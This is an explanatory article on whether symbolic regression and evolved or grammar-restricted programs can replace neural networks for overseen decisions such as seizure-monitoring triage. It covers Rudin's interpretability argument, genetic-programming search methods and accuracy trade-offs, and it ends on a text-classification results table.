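# Can symbolic regression and evolved programs replace neural networks where oversight is mandatory?

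## What is being compared, and why oversight makes it matter

In symbolic regression, a computer fits data by searching for both the form of a mathematical expression and its constants. Ordinary regression starts from a form the analyst has chosen, such as a straight line, and adjusts only the constants. Symbolic regression produces a formula, often short enough to print on one line. Closely related methods search for short programs that combine rules and arithmetic. A neural network computes its predictions from thousands or billions of learned numbers that nobody can follow one by one.

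The difference matters most where someone must answer for a decision, such as which patient a hospital treats first, who gets a loan, or whether a defendant goes free before trial. Laws or professional rules require such decisions to be open to review. Whether formulas and programs can replace neural networks for these decisions depends on how much accuracy the switch loses and what the reviewer gains from it.

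### One decision, two models

Critically ill patients can have seizures without outward signs. Continuous EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, detects them, but it is expensive and needs specialists to read it, so a neurologist has to decide which patients can come off the monitor. The treating team must be able to question that decision, and so must whoever reviews the case if the patient later has a seizure.

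Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017), in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, built a scoring system for this purpose from 5,427 recordings at three US hospitals. They called it 2HELPS2B, and this is all of it:

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Brief rhythmic discharges | 2 |
| Periodic discharges or rhythmic slow waves on one side of the brain, or independent periodic discharges on both | 1 |
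| Any earlier seizure | 1 |
| Sporadic epileptiform discharges (isolated abnormal spikes) | 1 |
| Any periodic or rhythmic pattern faster than 2 per second | 1 |
| Extra rhythmic, sharp or fast activity on top of such a pattern | 1 |

A total of 0 means a seizure risk of 5%, and the risk then climbs through 12, 27, 50, 73 and 88% to more than 95% for 6 or 7 points. These figures are the values of a single formula, with *s* for the total:

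$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,3-s}}$$

A patient with an earlier seizure and some isolated spikes has 2 points, hence a 27% risk. (In the data, 34% of patients with 2 points had seizures, so the formula is somewhat low there.)

In *Comparison of machine learning models for seizure prediction in hospitalized patients*, Struck, Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues (2019) trained the competing neural network on an enlarged version of the same database. It takes 39 inputs and passes them through layers of 256, 128, 128 and 64 units. Each layer multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds learned constants and applies a fixed nonlinear function. The network then converts the final 64 values into a probability. In total, it has about 68,000 learned weights and constants.

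The team compared the two models on 3,087 recordings held out of training. Patients with a predicted seizure risk under 5% counted as low-risk, the group that might safely come off the monitor. Under either model, 97% of that group had no seizure. The score placed 43% of all patients in the group and the network placed 38%, so the six-finding score did at least as well on the measure closest to the actual decision.

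The set-up favours the score in two ways. The database included the recordings the team had first used to build the score, although a refit on the training portion alone gave the same six terms and the same points. Both models also started from findings that trained EEG readers had already coded, rather than from the raw signal, which might have given a neural network more information.

Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting*, added the score to EEG reports at the University of Texas Medical Branch in January 2025, with a recommended monitoring time of 1 hour for 0 points, 12 hours for 1 and 24 hours for 2. Average monitoring time in low-risk patients fell by 22.5%, and none of those patients had a seizure while being monitored. Doctors did not always follow the recommendations, and patients with 0 points still spent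 an average of 16.4 hours on the monitor. Valaparla and colleagues observed that treating teams tend to monitor heavily sedated patients for longer, and anyone who reads the score's table can see that it doesn't include sedation.

### Which models count as black boxes

The seizure score is a short formula. Its designers fixed the form in advance, as a sum of points, and used an optimisation algorithm called RiskSLIM to choose the terms and the whole-number points. Symbolic regression, which they did not use, searches for the form as well. La Cava, Orzechowski and colleagues explain in *Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods and their Relative Performance* (2021) that most work on symbolic regression uses genetic programming, in which the computer keeps a population of candidate formulas, makes new ones by swapping parts between them, and discards those that fit badly. The same kind of search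 can evolve programs with comparisons and if-then branches. Program synthesis is the broader term for constructing programs automatically from examples, a specification or a measure of how well they perform.

A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no tests in which each answer leads to another test or to a prediction. An explainable boosting machine adds up one learned curve per input, plus some terms for pairs of inputs, so a reader can look up on a chart how much a patient's age contributed to the prediction. Gradient-boosted trees are a sum of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Each tree is easy to read on its own, but nobody can keep several hundred in mind and predict their sum.

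Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and a co-author of the 2017 seizure score, gives two reasons for calling a model a black box. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), she applies the term to functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and to functions that a company keeps secret. Disclosure would end the secrecy but not the complexity, and complexity is what distinguishes one kind of model from another. By that criterion, neural networks and gradient-boosted trees are both black boxes. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* groups them together because both fit surfaces to the data that are too convoluted for anyone to interpret.

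Short formulas, short programs, small trees and explainable boosting machines are interpretable by design, meaning that a person reads the model itself. They are not all readable in the same way. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) classes decision trees and symbolic regression as simulatable, which means that a person can work through the entire computation. It classes explainable boosting machines as decomposable, which means that a person can understand each part on its own, even if nobody would do the whole sum by hand.

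A model's family also doesn't guarantee that people can understand it. A decision tree with 200 conditions is too large to follow in practice, and *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (Aldeia, 2025) lists needless growth of formulas among the field's long-standing problems. A formula that fills a page is hardly better than a neural network for someone who has only a few hours to check it.

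### How to measure accuracy and size

For numerical targets, such as days in hospital, the usual measure is R², the share of the target's variance that a model accounts for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the true value, $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction and $\bar{y}$ is the mean of the true values. If three patients stay 2, 4 and 6 days and a model predicts 3, 4 and 6, its squared errors add up to 1. Always guessing the mean would give 8, so R² is 1 − 1/8, or 0.875.

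For yes-or-no outcomes, the usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. Suppose a model predicts risks of 0.8 and 0.4 for two patients with seizures, and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 for three without. There are six ways to pair a patient with seizures and one without, and the model ranks five of those pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.83.

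When positive cases are rare, AUROC can make a model look better than it is, and AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is more informative. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, recall is the share of real cases that the model flags, and AUPRC is in effect the average precision across all levels of recall. Suppose one person in a group of 1,000 has a disease and a model ranks ten healthy people above that person. AUROC is 0.99, but AUPRC is only about 0.09, because a doctor working down the list has to examine eleven people to find the one who is ill.

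Model size is the number of operators, inputs and constants in a formula. The expression 0.5*x* + sin(*z*) has three operators, two inputs and one constant, for a size of 6. The complete seizure formula, with the points written out, has a size of 20, while the network has about 68,000 constants, not counting operators. La Cava and colleagues warn that size is only a proxy for interpretability, since a simple model may still be impossible to interpret, or wrong.

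The comparison centres on the accuracy gap, the difference in test performance between the best black-box model and the best readable one on the same task. In the 2019 seizure comparison, the network had an AUROC of 0.85 and the six-term score 0.83, a small but statistically significant gap. The gap probably comes mostly from the score leaving out the other 33 inputs, rather than from hidden complexity in the data. An ordinary weighted sum of all 39 inputs reached 0.84, which the team could not distinguish statistically from the network's result.

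### Rudin's argument and the reply to it

Rudin's 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* remains the standard case for readable models. Its argument starts with post-hoc explanations, which are simpler models that an analyst fits to the outputs of a trained black box. An explanation's fidelity is its agreement with the black box. If fidelity were perfect, the explanation could replace the black box. A post-hoc explanation is therefore imperfect, and one that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%.

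A second model can mislead readers about a black box even when the two models' outputs agree well. Rudin gives the example of a black box that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in her datasets, so a second model that uses race can reproduce many of the same predictions. Its readers will then wrongly conclude that the black box relies on race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made roughly this mistake when it analysed COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in US bail and parole decisions.

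The argument also assumes that a model can be readable without being less accurate. Rudin makes this claim mainly for structured data with meaningful features, meaning tables whose columns stand for things like age or number of arrests. She writes that neural networks and boosted trees often do no better on such data than logistic regression or short rule lists, once the data is properly prepared.

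Rudin expects this because of the Rashomon set, which is all the models of a given class whose error is within a small margin of the best. A finite dataset rarely has one clearly best model, so the set can be large and varied, and Rudin argues that such a set probably contains a simple model. She grants that this model may be hard to find. Finding it takes computing time and expert labour, but she argues that for a high-stakes decision both are worth spending to avoid a flawed model.

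She then suggests a rule that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would make organisations report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

Rudin's argument is weakest at an early step, the claim that people who cannot trust the explanation of a black box cannot trust the black box either. A hospital may have grounds to trust a model without any explanation, because it can run the model on new patients and count the errors.

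The main reply to Rudin builds on this point. According to *Interpretable machine learning for genomics*, Watson and colleagues hold that doctors are obliged to use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, opaque or not. Suppose an opaque model catches 90 of every 100 sepsis cases and the best formula catches 80. A hospital that chooses the formula because staff can read it will miss ten more sepsis patients in every 100, and the formula's transparency does little to help them.

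How far this holds depends on the quality of the validation. *Stop comparing spells* (Mangalam and Kiyono, 2026) points out that the US Food and Drug Administration clears diagnostic algorithms on performance and does not require interpretability, but that many devices were cleared using past data from a single site. Sepsis predictors widely used in hospitals did worse when outsiders tested them. Formulas can also fail at a new hospital, but people reading them have a better chance of working out why.

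Rudin's rule and Watson's duty are in dispute only where the models differ in accuracy. The rule applies only to models that perform equally well, and between such models the duty gives no reason to prefer the black box. Rudin wrote that she had not yet found a high-stakes application that needed a black box, but granted that one could exist.

### Three things an overseer may want

"Readable" runs together several aims, and a model can serve one of them and fail another.

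An overseer, such as a nurse or a judge, may want to predict the model's output by hand, so that they can apply it without a computer and notice when the software returns something odd. This puts a hard limit on the model's size. For triage rules for injured children, *Predictability and stability testing to assess clinical decision instrument performance for children* allowed fewer than ten logical steps per rule, so that staff could assess each case in real time. The seizure score is well within this limit, but an explainable boosting machine with thirty curves exceeds it, although it is interpretable by design.

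Another aim is to prove that a property holds for every possible input, not only for the cases in a test set. For example, one might want a guarantee that an extra abnormal finding never lowers a patient's predicted risk. This takes one line to prove for the seizure score, because all the points are positive and the risk rises with the total. One could also check all 64 combinations of the six findings. With 39 yes-or-no inputs there would be about 550 billion combinations, which is too many to check for the network, so a proof needs more complex methods. La Cava and colleagues note that a formula can also be analysed beyond the range of the data, for example to see what happens as an input grows very large. These proofs and analyses are possible even when the formula is too long for mental arithmetic.

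The last aim is to contest a single decision. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* treats an explanation of why an outcome was reached as key to challenging it, and as what distinguishes accountability from merely releasing information. Rudin's lecture slides, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2021), give the example of Glenn Rodriguez, who was refused parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with 6% of forms with six entries.

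Correcting an error of that kind does not strictly require a readable model. If the prisoner's lawyer can correct the entry and run the model again, the change in the score shows that the error mattered. Mangalam and Kiyono call this property interrogability, and an opaque model can have it. But with an opaque model, the lawyer cannot easily see which of the 130 entries are worth checking, or argue that the rule itself is unreasonable.

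Reading a model's rules can also suggest the wrong reason for a decision. For example, a decision tree might first split loan applicants by age and then, on both branches, refuse anyone with an unpaid debt. The path for a refused 22-year-old contains "under 25" and "unpaid debt", although the debt alone determined the refusal, and an applicant who reads the path may well appeal on the wrong ground. *No silver bullet* argues that this problem is general, and that the reasons people find by inspecting even supposedly interpretable models can contain any amount of redundancy. For decision trees and decision lists, software can efficiently compute irreducible reasons, which contain no unnecessary conditions.

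## How evolutionary search builds a formula

Most symbolic regression uses genetic programming, which starts from random formulas, nearly all of them useless. It then repeats a cycle of selecting, recombining, fitting and discarding formulas, often for a hundred generations or more.

### Trees and a random start

The computer stores each formula as a tree, with operators at the branching points and inputs and constants at the tips. Every branch is itself a complete formula, so the computer can move it to another tree and still get a valid formula.

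Suppose four hospital patients have *x* chronic illnesses and a severity score of *z*, and the target *y* is their stay in days:

| Patient | *x* | *z* | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

A real search starts with hundreds or thousands of random trees, but two are enough here. Formula A is 3 + 2*x* and formula B is *xz* − 3. Each tree has five nodes (branching points and tips), so each formula has a size of 5. A predicts stays of 5, 7, 5 and 9 days. Its predictions are off by 3, 4, 0 and 2 days, for a mean squared error of 7.25. B is off by 3, 2, 2 and 2 days, for a mean squared error of 5.25.

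### Selecting parents

The computer usually chooses parents by tournament, drawing a few formulas at random and taking the one with the lowest error. B always wins a tournament against A, even though A is exactly right about patient 3 and B is two days off. A formula that is poor on average may contain a piece that works for an unusual group of patients, and tournaments tend to discard that piece.

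Epsilon-lexicase selection looks at one patient at a time. For each parent it needs, the computer shuffles the patients and goes down the list. At each patient *t* it finds the lowest error among the formulas and discards every formula whose error exceeds that by more than a tolerance:

$$\epsilon_t = \text{median}_j\,\bigl|\,e_{t,j} - \text{median}_k(e_{t,k})\,\bigr|$$

Here $e_{t,j}$ is the error of formula *j* on patient *t*. The process stops when one formula is left, or picks one at random if several remain after the last patient. On patient 2, A and B are off by 4 and 2 days, so the tolerance is 1 and A drops out. On patient 3, the errors are 0 and 2 days, so B drops out. The two tie on the other patients. The choice therefore depends on which of patients 2 and 3 comes up first, and each formula becomes a parent half the time.

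The original lexicase method had no tolerance and kept only the formulas with the best result on each case. Exact ties are rare with numerical targets, so a single case usually decided the selection. *Epsilon-Lexicase Selection for Regression* (2019) gives this as the reason the method performed poorly on such targets. The best tolerance is still not settled. In *Minimum variance threshold for epsilon-lexicase selection*, Aldeia, de França and La Cava (2024) proposed a different cut-off that did better on real-world datasets and about equally well on synthetic ones.

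### Crossover and mutation

Crossover swaps a branch of one parent for a branch of the other. If the *x* in A changes places with the *xz* in B, the children are C = 3 + 2*xz*, with seven nodes, and D = *x* − 3, with three. Their mean squared errors are 147.25 and 32.5, respectively, so both look much worse than either parent.

Aldeia notes that crossover, which randomly swaps parts between two formulas, may well produce a child worse than both parents, and that researchers have long argued over whether it helps at all. Mutation makes smaller changes to a single formula, such as replacing a plus with a minus, inserting or deleting a node, or growing a new random branch.

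### Fitting the constants

C looks hopeless because it inherited the constants 3 and 2 from a formula in which they multiplied and shifted something else. Early genetic programming drew constants at random and left evolution to sort them out, and it would almost certainly have discarded C. Modern systems fit the constants of a new formula before judging it:

| Formula | Nodes | Error before fitting | Fitted formula | Error after fitting |
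|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (parent) | 5 | 7.25 | 1.55 + 1.55*x* | 2.05 |
| B (parent) | 5 | 5.25 | *xz* − 1.75 | 3.69 |
| C (child) | 7 | 147.25 | 1.25 + 0.5*xz* | 0.19 |
| D (child) | 3 | 32.50 | *x* + 2.5 | 2.25 |

The worst of the four becomes the best by a wide margin, with no change to its form.

The standard tool for this is the Levenberg–Marquardt algorithm. Let **r** be the list of errors (prediction minus true value), and let **J** be a table of how much each prediction changes when each constant increases slightly. The algorithm changes the constants by

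$$\boldsymbol{\delta} = -(\mathbf{J}^\top\mathbf{J} + \lambda\mathbf{I})^{-1}\,\mathbf{J}^\top\mathbf{r}$$

and repeats. With a small λ, it jumps straight to where the errors would be smallest if the formula responded to its constants in a straight line. With a large λ, it takes a short, cautious step downhill. It lowers λ after a step that helps and raises it after one that doesn't.

C is linear in its constants, so one step with λ = 0 finds the best values. A formula with a constant inside an exponential needs many steps, and the algorithm may settle on a local optimum. Fitting takes the most computation in the cycle, so systems often allow only about ten steps per formula. A formula with a good form can therefore score badly because its constants are poorly fitted.

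### Survival and the final choice

There are now twice as many formulas, counting parents and children, as the computer can keep. Most current systems search for formulas that are both accurate and short, and many use a non-dominated sorting procedure called NSGA-II to choose which ones to keep. One formula dominates another if it is at least as accurate and at least as short, and better on at least one of the two. The formulas that no other formula dominates form the Pareto front.

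In the example, A dominates B because it has the same size and a lower error. None of A, C and D dominates another, so they form the front. NSGA-II fills the next generation from this front, then from the front of the remaining formulas, and so on. When a front has more formulas than there is room for, NSGA-II first keeps the two at the ends, then those with the most empty space around them. If there is room for only two, the three-node D and the seven-node C survive.

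After the last generation, someone has to pick one formula from the front. Training error cannot guide the choice, because the longest formula on the front always has the lowest training error. In *A flexible symbolic regression method for constructing interpretable clinical prediction models*, La Cava, Lee and colleagues (2023) searched for a model to identify patients whose high blood pressure resists treatment. Larger models kept doing better on the training patients, but on validation patients, whose data were not used for fitting, performance improved with size up to a point and then got worse. The team chose the model with the lowest validation error and then measured its performance on another 300 patients. This extra test is necessary because the chosen model's validation error is low partly by luck.

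A hospital may reasonably prefer a formula that is half as long as the one with the lowest validation error and almost as accurate. The front shows how much accuracy the hospital would give up.

### How five systems differ

Operon, a fast C++ system, attaches an adjustable weight to every input and fits all of the weights with Levenberg–Marquardt. *Symbolic Regression in Materials Science* (2022) describes how it stores each tree as a flat list, so that *xz* − 3 becomes *x*, *z*, ×, 3, −. Each branch is then an unbroken stretch of the list, which the computer can cut and paste quickly. Operon also treats two errors as equal when they differ by less than a set margin. Without this margin, a formula with ten extra nodes could stay on the front for an improvement in the sixth decimal place. *A precise symbolic emulator of the linear matter power spectrum* (2023), which used Operon in cosmology,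 reports that tuning the margin helped to produce accurate yet compact models.

GP-GOMEA puts a hard limit on formula size instead. In *Improving Model-based Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression of Small Expressions*, Virgolin, Alderliesten and colleagues (2019) give every formula the same tree template. With operators of at most two arguments and three levels below the root, the template has 15 positions, some of which may be inactive. In every generation, the program measures which positions tend to vary together across the population. It uses mutual information, a measure of how much knowing the symbol at one position helps predict the symbol at another. It groups the linked positions, then copies one whole group at a time from a random donor into each formula, undoing the change if the error rises. Combinations that work therefore have a good chance of staying together, whereas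 ordinary crossover might split them. The 2019 version drew its constants at random, but *Call for Action*, a benchmark of 25 methods by Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025), lists GP-GOMEA among those that now optimise them.

*Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes PySR, a Python package designed for scientists. PySR evolves many populations separately and occasionally lets formulas migrate between them. By default, only 1% of its steps are crossover, and the rest are mutations. A new formula replaces the oldest in the population, not the worst, which keeps an early successful formula from taking over. PySR periodically simplifies every formula and fits its constants.

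Its treatment of size is unusual. Many programs add a fixed penalty per node. PySR multiplies a formula's error by a factor that grows with how common formulas of that size have recently been:

$$\ell(E) = \ell_{\text{pred}}(E)\cdot \exp\bigl(\text{frecency}[C(E)]\bigr)$$

Here $\ell_{\text{pred}}(E)$ is the prediction error of formula *E*, $C(E)$ is its size, and "frecency" combines frequency and recency. If the population fills up with formulas of size 20, formulas of that size become less likely to be selected, and the search returns to shorter ones. At the end, PySR lists the most accurate formula it found at each size. Users can also rule out constructions they would struggle to read, such as a sine inside a sine.

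FEAT evolves the ingredients of a model rather than the whole of it. Each member of its population is a set of small trees φ₁ to φₖ, and each tree computes one new feature from the inputs. For yes-or-no outcomes FEAT combines them in a logistic model:

$$P(y=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1\varphi_1(\mathbf{x})+\dots+\beta_k\varphi_k(\mathbf{x}))}}$$

This is the same S-shaped curve as in the seizure score, but here the search builds the terms. In the blood-pressure model, one of the six features is whether a patient's average systolic pressure exceeds 128.6, with a weight of 0.95. FEAT selects parents by epsilon-lexicase and survivors by NSGA-II. *Learning concise representations for regression by evolving networks of trees* (2018) introduced FEAT with a search that starts from an ordinary linear model and builds the first random features mainly from the inputs with large weights in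 that model.

*Towards symbolic regression for interpretable clinical decision scores* (Aldeia, Romano and colleagues, 2025) presents Brush, which adds if-then branches to formulas because medical scores mix arithmetic with rules. Ordinary constant fitting cannot handle a rule's threshold. If a rule applies above a heart rate of 110, moving the threshold to 110.1 usually changes no predictions, so the fitting algorithm has no slope to follow.

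A split node in Brush has three branches: a condition $f_c$, a formula for cases where the condition exceeds a threshold τ, and a formula for the rest. Brush sets the threshold by

$$\tau^* = \arg\min_{\tau}\left(\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mathbf{l})}{|\mathbf{l}|} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mathbf{r})}{|\mathbf{r}|}\right)$$

where **l** holds the target values of the cases with $f_c \le \tau$, **r** holds those of the others, and the bars count the cases. In words, Aldeia and colleagues describe the quantity as the sum of the variances on the two sides. That matches the formula if Var stands for the total squared deviation from the group's mean.

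For the four patients, splitting at a severity of 3 gives stays of 2 and 3 days on one side and 5 and 7 on the other. The variances are 0.25 and 1, for a sum of 1.25. The best split on the number of illnesses gives 1.56, so Brush would choose severity. (If Var were already the ordinary variance, the formula would choose the number of illnesses instead, so anyone who reimplements Brush should check the code.)

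Brush takes three steps to fit a formula that contains a split. It fits the constants inside the condition, then finds the threshold. Finally, it holds the condition fixed and fits everything else, passing each branch only the cases that belong there. For yes-or-no outcomes, it places a logistic function at the root of the tree.

### Why the search is hard

Virgolin and Pissis (2022) proved in *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard* that no algorithm can quickly find the best formula in every case unless fast algorithms also exist for a large family of difficult problems. Most computer scientists think no such algorithms exist.

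The proof turns one of those problems into symbolic regression. The problem is to decide whether you can reach a target by adding up given whole numbers, using each as often as you like. With 6, 10 and 15 you can reach 31 but not 29. To express the first case as symbolic regression, we use a dataset with a single row, whose inputs are 6, 10 and 15 and whose target is 31, and allow only addition. A formula with zero error exists exactly when the sum is possible, and here it is $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$. A perfect symbolic regression algorithm would therefore also solve the number problem, which is hard when there are many large numbers.

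Real formulas contain constants, and a constant could fill any gap. Virgolin and Pissis rule this out by adding a second row in which all inputs and the target are 0, which forces the constant to be 0. *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph* (2024) offers another proof, meant to cover more complex expressions.

The theorem is about the worst case and about error on the training data. It doesn't imply that a typical medical dataset is hard, or that a hospital should want the formula with the lowest training error. But it does mean that if genetic programming finds no short formula that matches a neural network, one may still exist.

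The number of possible formulas grows quickly with their size and the number of inputs. A formula of size 7 with three two-argument operators has four tips, and its tree can take five shapes. With four operators to choose from, two inputs and one constant, that makes 5 × 4³ × 3⁴, or 25,920 formulas. With the 39 inputs of the seizure network, there are about 819 million, and at size 15 about 46 billion billion. PySR can narrow the search beforehand by using gradient-boosted trees to pick the most important inputs. A reviewer would want to know if this option was used, because a black box then decides which inputs the readable formula may contain.

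Much of this space is repetition, since *x* + *x* and 2*x* are different trees for the same function. In *The Inefficiency of Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression*, Kronberger, de Franca and colleagues (2024) listed every formula with one input variable and up to 10 nodes. They found 80,407 distinct formulas, against about 50 times as many trees, and 1,083,803 distinct formulas with up to 12 nodes. When they ran genetic programming on two physics datasets, it covered only a small fraction of the distinct formulas and kept returning to ones it had already tried. It was less likely to find the best formula than picking at random from the list of distinct formulas.

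That comparison puts genetic programming at a disadvantage. Compiling the list beforehand took 5 to 10 hours of computing for 12 nodes and a single input, and is infeasible for dozens of inputs. The team also used a basic textbook system, not Operon or PySR. Still, *Equality Graph Assisted Symbolic Regression* (de Franca and Kronberger, 2025) reports that up to 60% of all evaluations are wasted.

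### Bloat and what simplification can repair

Formulas also tend to grow during the search without becoming more accurate, which researchers call bloat. In *Less is More*, Virgolin, Medvet and colleagues (2022) attribute bloat partly to crossover and mutation, which replace or stack whole blocks of nodes. They found that several methods in the field's main benchmark produced formulas averaging more than 100 components, which in their experience is too large to interpret.

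Redundant constants are a less visible form of the same problem. Operon weights every input, so it would turn formula C into something like $c + (w_1 x)(w_2 z)$. The data determine only the product of the two weights, which should be 0.5. Weights of 1 and 0.5 fit exactly as well as 5 and 0.1, so the value of $w_1$ is arbitrary, and a reader would be wrong to take it for the effect of one more illness. The extra constant also makes Levenberg–Marquardt less reliable, because the algorithm can change both weights together without changing any prediction.

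A program can repair this with algebra by merging $w_1w_2$ into one constant, turning *x* + *x* into 2*x*, and canceling terms that add up to zero. To do so systematically, it can store a formula and its equivalent forms in an equality graph, then take the smallest. De Franca and Kronberger build their search around such a graph so that it tries only formulas it has not yet visited, and *Improving Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression with Equality Graphs* (2025) adds one to genetic programming. The method finds only the equivalences its rules cover. Because the graph can grow exponentially, in practice the computer stops after a few rounds.

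Simplifying formulas too often can hurt the search. Cranmer gives the example of *x·x* − *x·x*, which equals 0. If the program doesn't simplify it, a single mutation can turn it into *x·x* − *x·y*, which might be useful. PySR therefore simplifies only occasionally.

Brush goes beyond algebraic simplification by replacing a branch with a smaller one if the two give nearly the same predictions on the data. This needs no list of rules, but the match holds only for inputs like those in the data. Replacing sin(0.01*x*) with 0.01*x* barely changes the output while *x* stays below 30, but at *x* = 500 the original gives −0.96 and the replacement gives 5.

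La Cava and Lee's team restricted FEAT's operators and added simplification, which shrank the models to less than half their size on 20 benchmark problems with little loss of performance. Limiting each model to one evolved feature cut size by another 71%, but accuracy dropped markedly, which suggests that simplification eventually removes terms needed for prediction.

Algebra also cannot remove an input that doesn't belong in the formula if that input changes the output. Aldeia and Romano's team trained Brush to imitate a triage score based on breathing rate, heart rate, blood pressure and age, and one of the resulting models also used oxygen saturation in its last branch. That term changes the output, so someone who knows the score has to notice that it doesn't belong.

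### Searching without evolution

For very short formulas, a computer can try every candidate. This exhaustive search is sure to find the best formula within its limits, provided it also finds the best constants. Genetic programming offers no such guarantee. *Symbolic Regression by Exhaustive Search* (2021) adds that a small change in the data should change the formula only slightly, which genetic programming doesn't ensure either. A hospital that refits its model every year would then have to explain why the formula looks different. But exhaustive search takes a lot of computing time. For the galaxy data in Kronberger's study, fitting the constants of all the formulas took about five days on 320 processor cores, even with only one input.

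Pretrained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, write a formula for a new dataset directly, without an evolutionary search. Developers first train the network on a huge number of artificial datasets, each paired with the formula that generated it. One such system, NeSymReS, writes the formula's form and leaves the constants to a separate optimiser. Another, E2E, writes the constants too, but still needs an optimiser to refine them. The reviewer reads only the finished formula, so the network's opacity matters less than it would if the network made the decisions.

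These systems can handle only a limited number of inputs, and they tend to produce formulas like those in their training data. Aldeia cites tests from 2025 in which several of them failed to generalise beyond their training domain and did not perform competitively. Some newer systems therefore combine the two approaches. uDSR, for example, pairs a pretrained transformer with genetic programming, so random variation can still reach formulas the network would be unlikely to produce.

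## Writing decision programs in a restricted language

The search methods described so far can combine inputs in any way their operators allow, so a formula may multiply a patient's age by the sine of their oxygen saturation. A doctor can read that term but can't judge whether it makes medical sense. A domain-specific language is a small programming language without such operations. Its designer includes only operations that experts in the field would recognise, and the search produces only programs written in that language.

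### A triage language in ten lines

A grammar defines the language by listing what may replace each word in capitals:

```
 1  RULE  → LEVEL
 2  RULE  → if COND then LEVEL else RULE
 3  COND  → TEST
 4  COND  → TEST and COND
 5  TEST  → VITAL below NUMBER
 6  TEST  → VITAL above NUMBER
 7  TEST  → SIGN
 8  VITAL → heart rate | breathing rate | systolic pressure | oxygen saturation
 9  SIGN  → unresponsive | heavy bleeding
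10  LEVEL → red | yellow | green
```

A vertical bar separates alternatives, and NUMBER is a threshold that the computer fits to data. Every program starts as the single word RULE and is complete when it contains no more capitals. Here is one derivation:

| Lines applied | Program so far |
|---|---|
| (start) | RULE |
| 2 | if COND then LEVEL else RULE |
| 4 | if TEST and COND then LEVEL else RULE |
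| 3 | if TEST and TEST then LEVEL else RULE |
| 6, 5 | if VITAL above NUMBER and VITAL below NUMBER then LEVEL else RULE |
| 8, 8 | if heart rate above NUMBER and systolic pressure below NUMBER then LEVEL else RULE |
| 1 | if heart rate above NUMBER and systolic pressure below NUMBER then LEVEL else LEVEL |
| 10, 10 | if heart rate above NUMBER and systolic pressure below NUMBER then red else green |
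| (fitting) | if heart rate above 110 and systolic pressure below 90 then red else green |

The grammar guarantees some properties of every program before the search begins. Every "if" has an "else", so every patient with complete measurements gets exactly one level. No program can use a patient's postcode, because the grammar doesn't contain it.

The grammar can also exclude useful calculations. Doctors sometimes divide heart rate by systolic pressure to get a warning sign called the shock index, but this language has no division. The grammar also allows nonsense such as "if oxygen saturation above 97 then red", which would send healthy people to the front of the queue. A reviewer should check the grammar as well as the program.

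### Enumeration and evolution within a grammar

The simplest search tries every program in order of size. The grammar allows ten different tests (four vitals in two directions, plus two signs), which make 110 conditions of one or two tests. Each "if" pairs a condition with one of three levels, so adding an "if" multiplies the number of programs by 330. There are 990 programs with one "if", 326,700 with two and about 108 million with three, before the computer chooses any thresholds.

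Pruning makes the list shorter. The computer can skip "A and B" if it has already tried "B and A", and it can drop an unfinished program that is already too expensive. Shah, Zhan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Differentiable Programs with Admissible Neural Heuristics*, define the cost of a program as

$$s(\alpha) + \zeta(\alpha,\theta)$$

where $s$ adds up a fixed charge for every grammar line used in the program's structure α, and $\zeta$ is its error rate with fitted constants θ. Suppose each line costs 0.01. The program derived above used ten lines, so with an error rate of 12% it costs 0.22. If that is the best program so far, the computer can discard any unfinished program that has already used 22 lines. But it still has to work through all the shorter ones, including those with a hopeless first test.

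Grammar-guided genetic programming uses the usual evolutionary cycle to search only some of the possible programs. Crossover may only exchange branches of the same kind, such as a TEST for a TEST, so every child is a valid program.

*Data-Driven Regular Expressions Evolution for Medical Text Classification Using Genetic Programming* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2020) uses this approach to sort patients' questions to a Chinese online health service by medical topic. Its language has three operators. One matches any word from a list, another matches two expressions in a given order within a given distance, and the third excludes texts that contain certain words. An evolved rule might look for a word for pregnancy followed within 24 characters by "examination" or "test". When a mutation replaces a word, the new word is more likely to be one that often appears with the rest of the rule in real questions,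 which makes the rule easier to understand.

Liu and colleagues tested the rules on the 30 most common topics. These are the results with the dataset of 500,000 questions:

| Classifier | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved rules | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Convolutional neural network | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Network plus evolved rules | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Network plus rules edited by doctors | 0.94 | 0.88 |

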